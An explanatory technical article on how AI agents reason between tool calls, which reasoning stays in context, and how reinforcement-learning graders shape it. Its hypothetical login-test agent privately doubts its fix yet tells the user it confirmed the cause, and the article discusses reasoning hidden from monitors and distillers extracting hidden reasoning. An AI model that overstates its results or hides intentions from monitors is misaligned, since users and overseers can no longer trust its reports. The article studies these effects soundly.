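# Thinking between tool calls in agentic reinforcement learning: what stays in context and what graders see

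## How a model thinks between tool calls

In interleaved thinking, a large language model writes out reasoning between its calls to external tools, as well as before the first one. For example, a model fixing a program reasons about where the fault may be, opens a file, reasons about its contents, changes a line, and continues until it reports back to the user. By late 2026, this is the usual mode for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through many actions. The user may read this reasoning, and so may the model later in the same task and the system that scores the model during training.

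### Context, tools and reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's message, and anything else the surrounding software has included, such as the model's own earlier output. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called its chain of thought. Developers separate it from the answer, and each separate stretch is called a thinking block.

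A tool call is structured text, typically a function name and its arguments, that a model writes to request an action such as a web search or a change to a file. A program around the model, called the harness or scaffold, executes the call, adds the result to the context and has the model continue.

A step is one pass through this loop, in which the model produces a single completion containing any thinking, followed by a tool call or a final message. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's final reply and includes all the tool calls in between. Anthropic uses the same definition for its Claude models. *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, describes a whole tool-use loop as one assistant turn, although each tool result goes back to the model as a user message. Research papers often call a step a "turn". *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax's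 technical report on its own models, uses "turn t" for one round of reasoning, action and result. A paper about 50-turn trajectories may therefore describe what a user would experience as a single exchange.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, from the prompt through the thinking, tool calls and results to the final message. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and a grader scores them. The score is the reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make the outputs in high-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule that gives probabilities for the next output. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe how the field came to this method. Researchers first prompted unchanged models to use tools, then trained models to imitate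 recorded trajectories, and since about 2024 have used reinforcement learning, which can also teach a model to recover from errors that no recorded example contains.

The grader can be a test suite, another program, a reward model (a network trained to predict how good an output is) or a language model acting as judge. It need not receive the whole trajectory, and the portion it receives as input is its grader view. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. These terms also apply to training. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Each grader evaluates some portion of the transcript or the outcome. An outcome reward is given for the end result, and a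 process reward is given for individual steps.

With a single prompt and no tools, the model thinks once and responds once. A developer who wants to keep the chain of thought from the grader removes it and submits only the response, which is called response-only grading. An agent's attempt has several thinking blocks with actions between them, so a developer who grades the whole trajectory has to decide what to do with each kind of text.

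### From ReAct to interleaved thinking

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the pattern its best-known early form. They used a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, and no reinforcement learning. Their prompts contained between one and six worked examples in which a person had written down thoughts among the actions. Formally, they took the set of actions open to the agent and added the whole space of language to it, so that a thought became one more kind of action. The agent's context at time t is

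c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation from the environment and each a an action. An ordinary action affects the environment and brings back an observation. A thought â_t affects nothing outside and brings back nothing. It only extends the context, to c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), where it can support later reasoning or action. In this formulation a thought that vanished from the context would lose its purpose.

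On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct scored 60.9%, above actions alone (58.9%) and reasoning alone (56.3%). On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4%, above actions alone (25.7%) but below reasoning alone (29.4%). Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In one frequent error, the model repeated the same thought and action in a loop.

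Researchers dispute whether the interleaving itself produced the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models did better on a text-based household game when given chain-of-thought examples without the interleaving, and that replacing the thoughts with weaker or even irrelevant guidance did no harm. Both works studied prompted models, so neither establishes whether interleaving helps models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

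Early reasoning models went back to thinking only once, at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had an extended thinking mode in which it reasoned before beginning its response. Alex Albert of Anthropic later told SiliconANGLE (2025) that earlier models did all their reasoning up front and then called tools. Such a model could plan, but it had no thinking block after a tool call in which to consider a surprising result.

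Anthropic offered a workaround, the "think" tool, which gave the model a place to write a thought in the middle of a chain of calls, much as in ReAct. Calling it fetched no information and had no other effect. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 37.0% of attempts without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about airline policy. Much of that gain came from the prompt, since the tool without it did about as well as extended thinking. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic has since added a note to its post about the tool, recommending extended thinking instead in most cases.

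Native reasoning between tool calls arrived in spring 2025. On April 16, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it had trained through reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them. Both call tools within their chain of thought, and OpenAI told developers that during training the reasoning had persisted between tool calls within a turn. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude 4 with a beta feature that lets the models alternate between reasoning and tool use.

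Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares tool use with and without interleaved thinking. In its example, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model thinks once to plan a calculation and a database query, then calls the calculator, queries the database, and answers with no further thinking blocks. With interleaving, it also thinks after the calculator returns $7,500 and after the database returns an average of $5,200, then answers that the revenue is 44% higher. The two versions make the same tool calls and differ only in where the model can think. This difference matters little for arithmetic but a good deal when a result contradicts the plan.

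In late 2026, interleaving needs no special setting on current Claude models. It is automatic wherever Anthropic supports adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how much to think. Developers cannot turn thinking off on several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some older models still need a beta setting to interleave, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cannot interleave at all. With adaptive thinking, a given step may contain no thinking. Developers who use these models receive at most a summary of the thinking, though the model can work from the full text.

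A model with access to a tool does not necessarily use it while reasoning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that Qwen3 thinking models given a Python tool for competition mathematics made almost no tool calls across 400 attempts and kept reasoning in text. Training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning, taught them to combine reasoning with tool calls.

Definitions of interleaved thinking do not all cover the same ground. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* writes a trajectory as

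τ = (r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, …, r_T, a_T, o_T),

with r for reasoning, a for action and o for the tool's output, and requires each r_t to draw on everything before it, earlier reasoning included. That folds two properties into one term. A model can think afresh after every tool result even if the software has deleted its previous thinking, an arrangement that MiniMax treats as a rival design. It is clearer to let interleaved thinking mean only that thinking resumes after tool results, and to call the keeping of earlier thinking blocks in the context retention. Retention rules vary between models and developers.

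### A failing login test

Suppose a user gives a coding agent a 500-token prompt asking it to find and fix the cause of a failing login test. The agent takes four steps, all within one turn. The table gives the length of each part in tokens.

| Step | Thinking | Tool call or message | Tool result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Call to read a file: 50 | Contents of the file: 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | Edit to the file: 150 | Notice that the edit succeeded: 50 |
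| 3 | 200 | Call to run the test: 50 | Test output: 300 |
| 4 | 100 | Final message: 150 | None |

At step 1 the model suspects that login sessions expire too early and opens the file that handles them. At step 2 it finds a line that could cause this and changes it. In its thinking at step 3, it acknowledges that the line is a plausible culprit but that nothing so far has confirmed that it caused the failure. It then runs the test, which passes. At step 4 it thinks briefly and tells the user that it has confirmed the cause and fixed it.

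The final message overstates what the agent knows. The test passing after the edit is some evidence that the edit worked, but tests of this sort sometimes fail intermittently, and the agent never ran this one before the edit to confirm that it failed. The agent's doubt appears only in the 200 tokens of thinking at step 3, so a user who reads just the final message won't see it.

Such gaps are one reason people monitor chains of thought. A monitor, either a person or a second model, reads the reasoning for signs of error, deception or harmful intent that the actions do not reveal. In its own evaluations, OpenAI found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists conditions that must all hold for the method to work: the model must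 need written reasoning for hard tasks, the text must be readable and must reflect the computation behind the answer, and the monitor must catch harm that it would miss from actions alone. Some of these conditions are weakening. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Training can also make monitoring less reliable, because penalising a model for what its reasoning contains may teach it to hide an intention while keeping the behaviour. It therefore matters whether a grader has also seen the text that a monitor relies on.

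In the login example, the model writes 1,400 tokens, of which 1,000 are thinking. By the start of step 4, it has written 900 tokens of thinking, including its admission of doubt. The harness may keep that text in the context or delete it, and the developer may include it in the grader's input or leave it out. These choices are independent, so the grader can receive thinking that the model can no longer read.

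## Which thinking stays in context, according to developers' documentation

A language model remembers nothing between completions. Software therefore has to rebuild its context at every step, with or without the earlier thinking.

With a hosted model, the developer's harness sends the conversation to the company's API (application programming interface), and the company's server puts all or part of it into the model's context. Thinking can be missing from the context because the harness didn't send it or because the server removed it. With downloadable weights, whoever runs the model controls both steps and can rewrite the retention rule, which is in the chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads.

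### Claude's rules

A tool call interrupts Claude partway through a response, and Claude continues the same response once the harness sends back the result. Anthropic requires the harness to include every thinking block from the turn so far, complete and unmodified, because the model has to pick up the reasoning that led to the call. The thinking blocks in the latest assistant message must also stay in their original order.

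In the login example, a Claude model that interleaves its thinking therefore begins step 4 with 3,000 tokens of context, including all 900 tokens of its earlier thinking.

Once the turn ends and the user writes again, the rules depend on the model. Thinking from all earlier turns stays in context for every Fable and Mythos model, Claude Haiku 5.5, Opus models from version 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from version 4.6 onwards. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to Claude Haiku 4.5, keep only the thinking from the current turn. For these older models, Anthropic's server removes all earlier thinking when the user sends anything other than a tool result, even if the harness has sent it.

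Suppose the user replies to the agent's report with a 50-token question, asking how the agent knows that this line caused the failure. The number of tokens in context then depends on the model.

| Part of the context | Claude Opus 5.5 (keeps all turns) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (keeps the current turn) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original request | 500 | 500 |
| Thinking from steps 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tool calls and final message | 400 | 400 |
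| Tool results | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Follow-up question | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 3,300 | 2,300 |

Opus 5.5 can read its earlier doubt and repeat it to the user. Sonnet 4.5 can read its statement that it confirmed the cause, but not the doubt. It could still find that it never ran the test before the edit, but only by working this out again from the tool calls.

Retained thinking takes up space in the context, and Anthropic charges for it as input. But keeping it saves some processing through prompt caching, in which the server stores its processing of the start of a context and reuses it if the next request begins with the same text. Deleting a thinking block changes the text from that point on, so the server has to process the rest again. Anthropic states that keeping the blocks does not harm performance.

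In its instructions for leaving the older manual thinking mode, Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 strip thinking from earlier turns, while models numbered 4.6 and higher keep it. A developer who switches from one group to the other can therefore change what stays in context without noticing.

The two rules have the same effect when an agent works for hours on a single request, because the whole job is one turn. They differ when the user adds a message halfway through the task. On an older model, that message starts a new turn, and the model loses the reasoning behind its work so far.

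### What developers receive of Claude's reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking. Claude 4 models return a summary, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains, and no setting currently gives developers the raw text.

Each thinking block now has a field for readable text and a field called the signature, which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer cannot read the signature but returns it with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to put the original reasoning back into the context. The readable field contains either a summary or nothing. On Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the default is a summary. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Leaving it empty lets the final response start arriving sooner, but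 the developer still pays for all the thinking.

A separate model writes the summaries, and the model that did the thinking never receives them. In the login example, Claude would still read its full 200 tokens of thinking from step 3, while the developer might get a sentence or two, which might leave out the doubt. Writing text into an empty field would not change what Claude reads, because the server ignores that text and rebuilds the thinking from the signature.

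This arrangement limits outside graders, but not Anthropic in its own training. A company that scores Claude's trajectories with its own judge can show the judge only summaries of Claude's reasoning, at best. Asking Claude to copy its reasoning into the response is not a reliable workaround, because several recent models may refuse.

When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety, the API returns a separate kind of block containing only encrypted data. The harness has to send this block back too. Code that keeps only blocks labeled "thinking" will silently discard it.

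### Progress updates

Some thinking blocks contain a progress update instead of reasoning. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, can write these updates between tool calls to describe, for the person watching the agent, what the model has just found and what it will do next. Each update arrives as a thinking block with its own signature, immediately before the tool call it introduces. The model writes at most one update per call and may skip it. Updates are less frequent at higher effort settings and in long chains of calls.

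At step 3 of the login example, a progress update might read, "Changed the session expiry. Running the login test." The doubt about the cause would be in a separate reasoning block at the same step. The two blocks are meant for different readers, and the model can produce either without the other. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off the thinking that comes before a response and still receive progress updates.

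Developers get a summary of the update, usually one or two sentences, while the model reads the full update when the harness returns it. If a developer asks for summaries of all thinking, nothing distinguishes an update from reasoning. A display setting now in beta leaves the reasoning blocks empty and fills in only the updates, so an application can show users a status line.

Counting thinking blocks in a log may therefore overstate how often a model reasoned. For anyone who wants to grade only what users see, removing every thinking block from the grader's input would remove too much, because these notes were written for the user.

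### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI's counterpart to a thinking block is a reasoning item. It can contain an identifier, a summary if the developer requests one, and the encrypted reasoning, but never the raw text. A developer can let OpenAI store the conversation and refer to the previous response by its identifier. If the application keeps the history itself, OpenAI instructs developers to send back every item of each response, including the encrypted reasoning.

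By default in May 2025, OpenAI's models discarded their reasoning only after a turn ended, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). The guide counts the request that carries a tool result as part of the same turn, and tells developers to return reasoning items along with tool results. OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025), from a month earlier, warns that the API will return an error if a developer manages the history and leaves the reasoning out. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could therefore read their earlier thinking between tool calls but lost it when the user wrote again, much like the older Claude models.

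The default for keeping reasoning from earlier turns changed with the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives July 9 as the family's release date and lists "persisted reasoning" among its new features. According to OpenAI's current guide, a setting called reasoning.context now controls which reasoning the model can read. The value "current_turn" limits the model to reasoning from the turn in progress, while "all_turns" adds any compatible reasoning from earlier turns that the request makes available. GPT-5.6 models default to "all_turns", and earlier models default to "current_turn". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning as a feature that GPT-6 supports. Each response reports which mode applied, so developers can check the rule for a particular model.

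If the user in the login example asked GPT-5.5 the same follow-up question, the model would by default answer without its 1,000 tokens of earlier thinking. GPT-5.6 would have them, but only if the application had stored or returned the reasoning items.

### Retention rules compared

The table gives the default rules, assuming that the application returns everything it should.

| Models | Thinking from the current turn | Thinking from earlier turns | What developers can read |
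|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus; Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet; Haiku 5.5; Fable; Mythos | Kept | Kept | Summary or empty field |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet; Haiku up to 4.5 | Kept | Removed at the next user message | Summary; full text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept | Kept | Summary on request |
| GPT-6 models | Kept | Supported; each response reports the mode used | Summary on request |
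| OpenAI reasoning models before GPT-5.6 | Kept | Left out | Summary on request, where the model supports it |

Other developers have similar arrangements. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* recommends that applications using its reasoning models request encrypted reasoning content, which preserves the reasoning across turns. MiniMax defines interleaved thinking to include retaining the reasoning.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models can keep more of their past thinking in context than their early 2025 models could. Developers who use Claude can now read less of its thinking.

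### Changes of model, account or history

Even where the default is to keep all thinking, a company's server may withhold some of it from a model. A common cause is a switch between models mid-conversation. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read earlier thinking from Claude Opus 5.5, but the server drops Fable 5.1's thinking when a developer switches to Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read each other's thinking blocks on that API, but no other model can read theirs. OpenAI keeps reasoning when a developer moves to a more capable model in the same family, and removes it when the developer moves to a less capable model or a different family.

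OpenAI describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the same reason for a newer check, which ties each thinking block to the instructions, tool definitions and messages that came before it. Despite its name, the check doesn't set how long thinking stays in context. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by rewriting the earlier conversation. The API now returns an error if that earlier text has changed. Developers can choose to have the affected thinking blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without them.

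The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. The check also affects honest developers, because harnesses often shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools during a task. Anthropic warns that removing the blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, presumably because it has to redo some of its thinking.

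OpenAI introduced a comparable check with GPT-6.2. If a developer edits or inserts something before a reasoning item, for example by rewriting a tool result, the server drops the reasoning item and reports why. Deleting a whole item does not by itself cause the server to do this.

On Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account, can use that block. Anthropic drops blocks from other accounts without returning an error, so a researcher who replays someone else's recorded trajectory may give the model the actions without the thinking behind them.

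### Clearing and compaction

When a long task fills the context, developers have to choose what to remove. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that delete particular kinds of text. One setting deletes all thinking except the blocks from a chosen number of recent turns. The turn in progress counts towards that number, which defaults to one, even on models that otherwise keep all thinking. In the login example, the follow-up question starts a new turn, so the default would delete all 1,000 tokens of earlier thinking, and Claude Opus 5.5 would read the same 2,300 tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

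For this setting, a user message continues the current turn only if it contains nothing but tool results. If a harness adds a reminder in ordinary text beside a tool result, it accidentally starts a new turn, and a developer who keeps thinking from only one turn would lose the thinking from earlier in the task.

Another setting deletes old tool results. By default, it takes effect when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results, and replaces each older result with a short placeholder. The older tool calls stay in context. Used alone, the setting can leave a model's thoughts about a file in context after the file's contents have been removed. Anthropic can combine it with a memory tool, which lets Claude save important details to a file before the results are deleted.

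All this editing happens on Anthropic's server, and the developer's own copy of the conversation stays complete. A stored transcript may therefore contain text that the model could not read when it acted. Anyone studying such a transcript needs the record of edits that comes with each response, which gives the number of turns or tool results cleared.

Compaction replaces old text with a summary instead of deleting selected parts. In one version, which runs in the developer's software, Claude writes a summary once the conversation passes 100,000 tokens by default, and this summary replaces the entire history. In Anthropic's example, more than 50 exchanges shrink to between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Under the standard prompt, the summary should cover the task, the current state, decisions and the reasons for them, failed approaches, next steps and open questions. The agent's doubt about the login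 fault could survive as an open question, but only if the model included it.

Anthropic also runs compaction on its server. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that when the input passes a set size, the API generates a summary and, on later requests, drops everything before the summary. Developers can instead choose when to request a summary, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends doing so wherever that option is available.

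OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI, carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. Developers cannot read this item to check whether a particular doubt is still there, as they could with a plain-text summary, so they can only watch how the model behaves afterwards.

### When software loses the thinking

For about two weeks in spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly deleted the agent's old thinking in some sessions. On March 26, Anthropic had released a change meant to save money when users returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the server's cache would have expired and the server would have to process the whole conversation again, so the software was supposed to delete old thinking once to shorten the request. Instead, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*,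 it deleted old thinking at every turn for the rest of the session.

If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning for its current task. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Each deletion also invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

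The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10. It had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of testing, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The episode shows that a fault in retaining thinking can look to users like a fault in the model, but it doesn't show how much the missing thinking mattered. Claude Code also ran at a lower default effort setting from March 4 to April 7, which overlapped with most of the episode, so some complaints may have had a different cause. Controlled experiments can separate these effects better.

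Smaller mistakes can also lose reasoning. Anthropic warns developers that leaving out thinking blocks loses the reasoning in them, even when the API reports no error. If an application turns thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API silently disables thinking for that request and may remove the thinking that the application sent. OpenAI removed one source of such mistakes for GPT-6 Astra by allowing tool calls only through its Responses API, the interface that carries reasoning items, and no longer through the older Chat Completions interface.

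These rules apply to deployed models, and a company could train a model under one retention rule and deploy it under another. OpenAI's 2025 guide gives a rare hint about training when it says developers could leave out reasoning from earlier turns because "the model is trained to produce the best output without them". This concerns what the model could read and doesn't show what its graders saw. During training, a company generates the chain of thought on its own machines, so the encryption and summaries don't restrict its access to the text. It can give a grader all, part or none of that text, whatever it later shows to customers.

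## How reward reaches thinking that the grader cannot read

A grader returns a score, and the training algorithm applies it to everything the model wrote during the attempt. Removing the thinking from the grader's input changes what the score is based on, but the algorithm still uses the score to make that thinking more or less likely. The score's effect on a particular thought depends partly on whether that thought stays in the model's context at later steps.

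### Trajectories and contexts in symbols

A trajectory τ of T steps again consists of thinking r_t, actions a_t and tool results o_t, and it ends with the final message a_T. Let H_t be the context at the start of step t, so that H_1 is the user's prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives two rules for building the next context. Under retention, the harness appends everything from the step:

H_{t+1} = H_t + (r_t, a_t, o_t).

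Under deletion, it leaves out the thinking:

H_{t+1} = H_t + (a_t, o_t).

The plus sign means joining text end to end. Deletion in this sense happens after every step, not just between turns as in older Claude and OpenAI models.

At each step, a model with weights θ samples its thinking r_t and then an action a_t. Let π_θ(r_t, a_t | H_t) be the probability that it writes exactly r_t and a_t in context H_t. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each conditioned on H_t and the tokens already written in that step.

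### The policy gradient and the loss mask

Training tries to raise J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average reward over the attempts that the model would make. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of factors from the model and from its environment:

p_θ(τ) = π_θ(r_1, a_1 | H_1) · P(o_1) · π_θ(r_2, a_2 | H_2) · P(o_2) ⋯ π_θ(r_T, a_T | H_T).

Each P(o_t) is the chance of a particular tool result, such as a passing test, given what the agent has done so far. To find out how the weights should change, we differentiate J. The identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p turns the derivative of an average into an average of derivatives, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

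∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(r_t, a_t | H_t) ].

This is the policy gradient. The environment's factors drop out because they do not depend on the weights, leaving a term for every token the model wrote, multiplied by the reward. If a developer also rewards individual steps, as MiniMax does, each step's term is multiplied by the rewards from that step onwards.

In practice, algorithms replace the reward with an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than some baseline. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt gets that same advantage.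 If two of four attempts at the login task earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In a successful attempt, all 1,400 tokens that the agent wrote would get +1, including the 200 at step 3 in which it doubted its own diagnosis.

To compute the update, a trainer runs the model over the recorded text and gets the probability of each next token. The recorded text also contains the prompt and the tool results, so a loss mask marks which tokens count. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, sets the mask to 1 for tokens the policy sampled and to 0 for everything else. *Polar* (2026), a system for training agents inside existing harnesses, uses the same rule. Without the mask, a successful login attempt would train the model to write out the contents of the file it opened, because the model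 assigns some probability to that text even though it didn't write it.

Thinking tokens get a mask of 1 because the model wrote them, and the derivation applies to them just as it does to tool calls. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which the reward depends on the final state of the trajectory while the loss covers both reasoning and action tokens. A developer could instead set the mask to 0 for thinking tokens, but the model would then get no direct training in how to reason. Its thinking could still change, because the same weights produce the thinking and the actions.

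### Direct and indirect pressure

Let V(τ) be the grader view and g the grader's scoring rule, so that R(τ) = g(V(τ)). For a test suite, V(τ) is the final state of the code. For a judge that reads the transcript without the thinking, it is

V(τ) = (H_1, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_T).

If the grader's view omits the thinking, any two trajectories with the same visible part get the same score, or the same average score if the judge's scores vary from run to run. Suppose one agent doubts its diagnosis at step 3 of the login task while another feels sure, but both make the same tool calls and write the same final message. The grader cannot tell the two attempts apart, but each update acts on that attempt's own thinking tokens, which express doubt in the first and confidence in the second.

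Over many attempts, what matters is what tends to follow each thought. In a given context H, let Q(r) be the average reward of the attempts in which the model writes the thought r. The part of the policy gradient that acts on the thought is then

E[ Q(r) · ∇ log π_θ(r | H) ].

If doubt and confidence led to the same actions equally often, Q would be the same for both, and the model could not raise its average reward by swapping one for the other. But a thought usually changes what comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives 1 to a final message that claims a confirmed cause and 0.5 to one that admits uncertainty, and that the agent admits uncertainty in 60% of the attempts in which it doubted at step 3 and in 10% of the others. Attempts with doubt then earn 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 on average, and attempts without it earn 0.95. Training would therefore make the doubt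 rarer, even though the judge never read it.

A grader that ran the login test twenty times could have the opposite effect, because it would catch a fix that worked only intermittently. An agent that doubted its diagnosis might check more carefully and score higher, so training would make the doubt more common.

Reward puts indirect pressure on thinking that the grader cannot read. Pressure is direct when the grader reads the thinking, so that V(τ) includes r_1 to r_T. Two trajectories that differ only in their thinking can then get different scores. A judge that penalizes doubt could lower the score because of the doubt at step 3, even if every action stayed the same, and the model could recover the lost reward by rewording its thoughts without changing its behaviour. Under indirect pressure, rewording a thought raises the reward only if it changes something in the grader view.

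Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare thinking that no grader reads to a network's internal activations, since training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. For this reason, they argue, such thinking may reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its visible output. But they also list ways in which a grader that reads only outputs could make the thinking less revealing:

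- The weights that produce the output also produce the thinking, so training the output to look good may change the thinking as well, an effect known as spillover.
- People who see the thinking while rating outputs may let it affect their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings can learn their preferences without ever reading a chain of thought.
- Developers may use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that models exploit. Over several training runs, this could favour models whose thinking the monitor fails to flag.

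The policy gradient accounts only for the effect of shared weights. Raters' preferences enter through the scoring rule g before training begins, and selection by monitors happens between runs.

### What retention changes

Under deletion, r_1 is missing from H_2 and from every later context. Once the model has written a_1, the rest of the attempt no longer depends on r_1. If the grader cannot read the thinking either, the average reward after r_1 is

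Q(r_1) = Σ π_θ(a_1 | H_1, r_1) · W(a_1),

where the sum runs over possible first actions and W(a_1) is the average reward once the model has taken that action. The thought matters only through its effect on the first action. Under retention, r_1 is part of every later context, so W(a_1) becomes W(r_1, a_1), and the thought can also affect the reward through what the model does at steps 2 to T.

Suppose the agent's first thought in the login task includes a backup plan to check the cookie settings if session expiry isn't the cause. It then opens the session file, as it would have without the plan. Under deletion, the plan is gone by step 2, so attempts with and without it are equally likely to succeed. Under retention, the plan may help the agent recover from a wrong diagnosis, and training then reinforces the habit of writing such plans. Retention should therefore favour thinking that works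 as notes for later steps, while deletion should favour thinking that gets the next action right. Deletion also creates an incentive for the model to put anything it will need later in its visible output, such as a code comment, where a grader may read it.

The same applies to the doubt at step 3. Under retention, the agent can read that doubt when it writes its final message, so a judge's preference for confident messages can affect the thinking at step 3. Under deletion, the doubt affects only the decision to run the test. If confident agents run the same test, the gap between 0.70 and 0.95 disappears for step 3, and the judge's preference affects the thinking at step 4 instead.

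Under either rule, GRPO gives every token in r_1 the advantage of the whole attempt, including any part that came from later luck. The resulting noise in the update averages out only over many attempts.

### Token counts for the login test

The two rules also require different amounts of computation. The table gives token counts for the login example, leaving out the few tokens that a chat template adds around each message.

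| Step | Context with retention | Context with deletion | Tokens the model writes | Training sample with deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,950 | 1,550 | 450 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 2,450 | 1,750 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 250 | 2,350 |
| Total | | | 1,400 | 7,300 |

Under retention, each context begins with the entire previous context and the model's full response. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension Property in Multi-Turn RL*, a guide from an AI company that offers a training service, calls this the extension property. A language model's probability for a token depends only on the text before it, so a trainer can process the final 3,250-token sequence once and compute each sampled token's probability in its original context. The mask is 1 for 1,400 of these tokens and 0 for the other 1,850.

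Deleting the thinking breaks the extension property. At step 1 the model wrote its tool call after 400 tokens of thinking, but in the context for step 2 the same call comes straight after the prompt. No single sequence contains both versions, so the trainer needs four samples with a total of 7,300 tokens. The same 1,400 tokens carry loss, each in the sample for the step that produced it. Earlier tool calls get a mask of 0 when they reappear in later samples, because training on them there would teach the model to call tools without thinking first.

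The gap widens as tasks get longer because, according to Thinking Machines, computation grows in proportion to T when the extension property holds and to T² when it fails. But retained thinking fills the context window sooner. As a compromise, the guide suggests keeping all thinking for, say, ten rounds of conversation, deleting it all at once, and then starting to accumulate it again. Each deletion starts a new training sample, so ten rounds produce one sample instead of ten.

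### Computing shared text once

MiniMax treats each pair of a context and a completion as a separate training sample, even if the harness has changed the context since the previous completion. Many samples begin with the same text, which a simple trainer would process again for each one. In prefix-tree merging, the trainer arranges the samples in a tree that branches where they diverge, and processes each shared beginning once. It then computes the loss separately for each sample, so the result is mathematically the same as training on them one by one.

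| Rule in the login example | Tokens in four separate samples | Tokens after merging | Upper limit on speedup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retention | 9,300 | 3,250 | 2.9 times |
| Deletion | 7,300 | 3,500 | 2.1 times |

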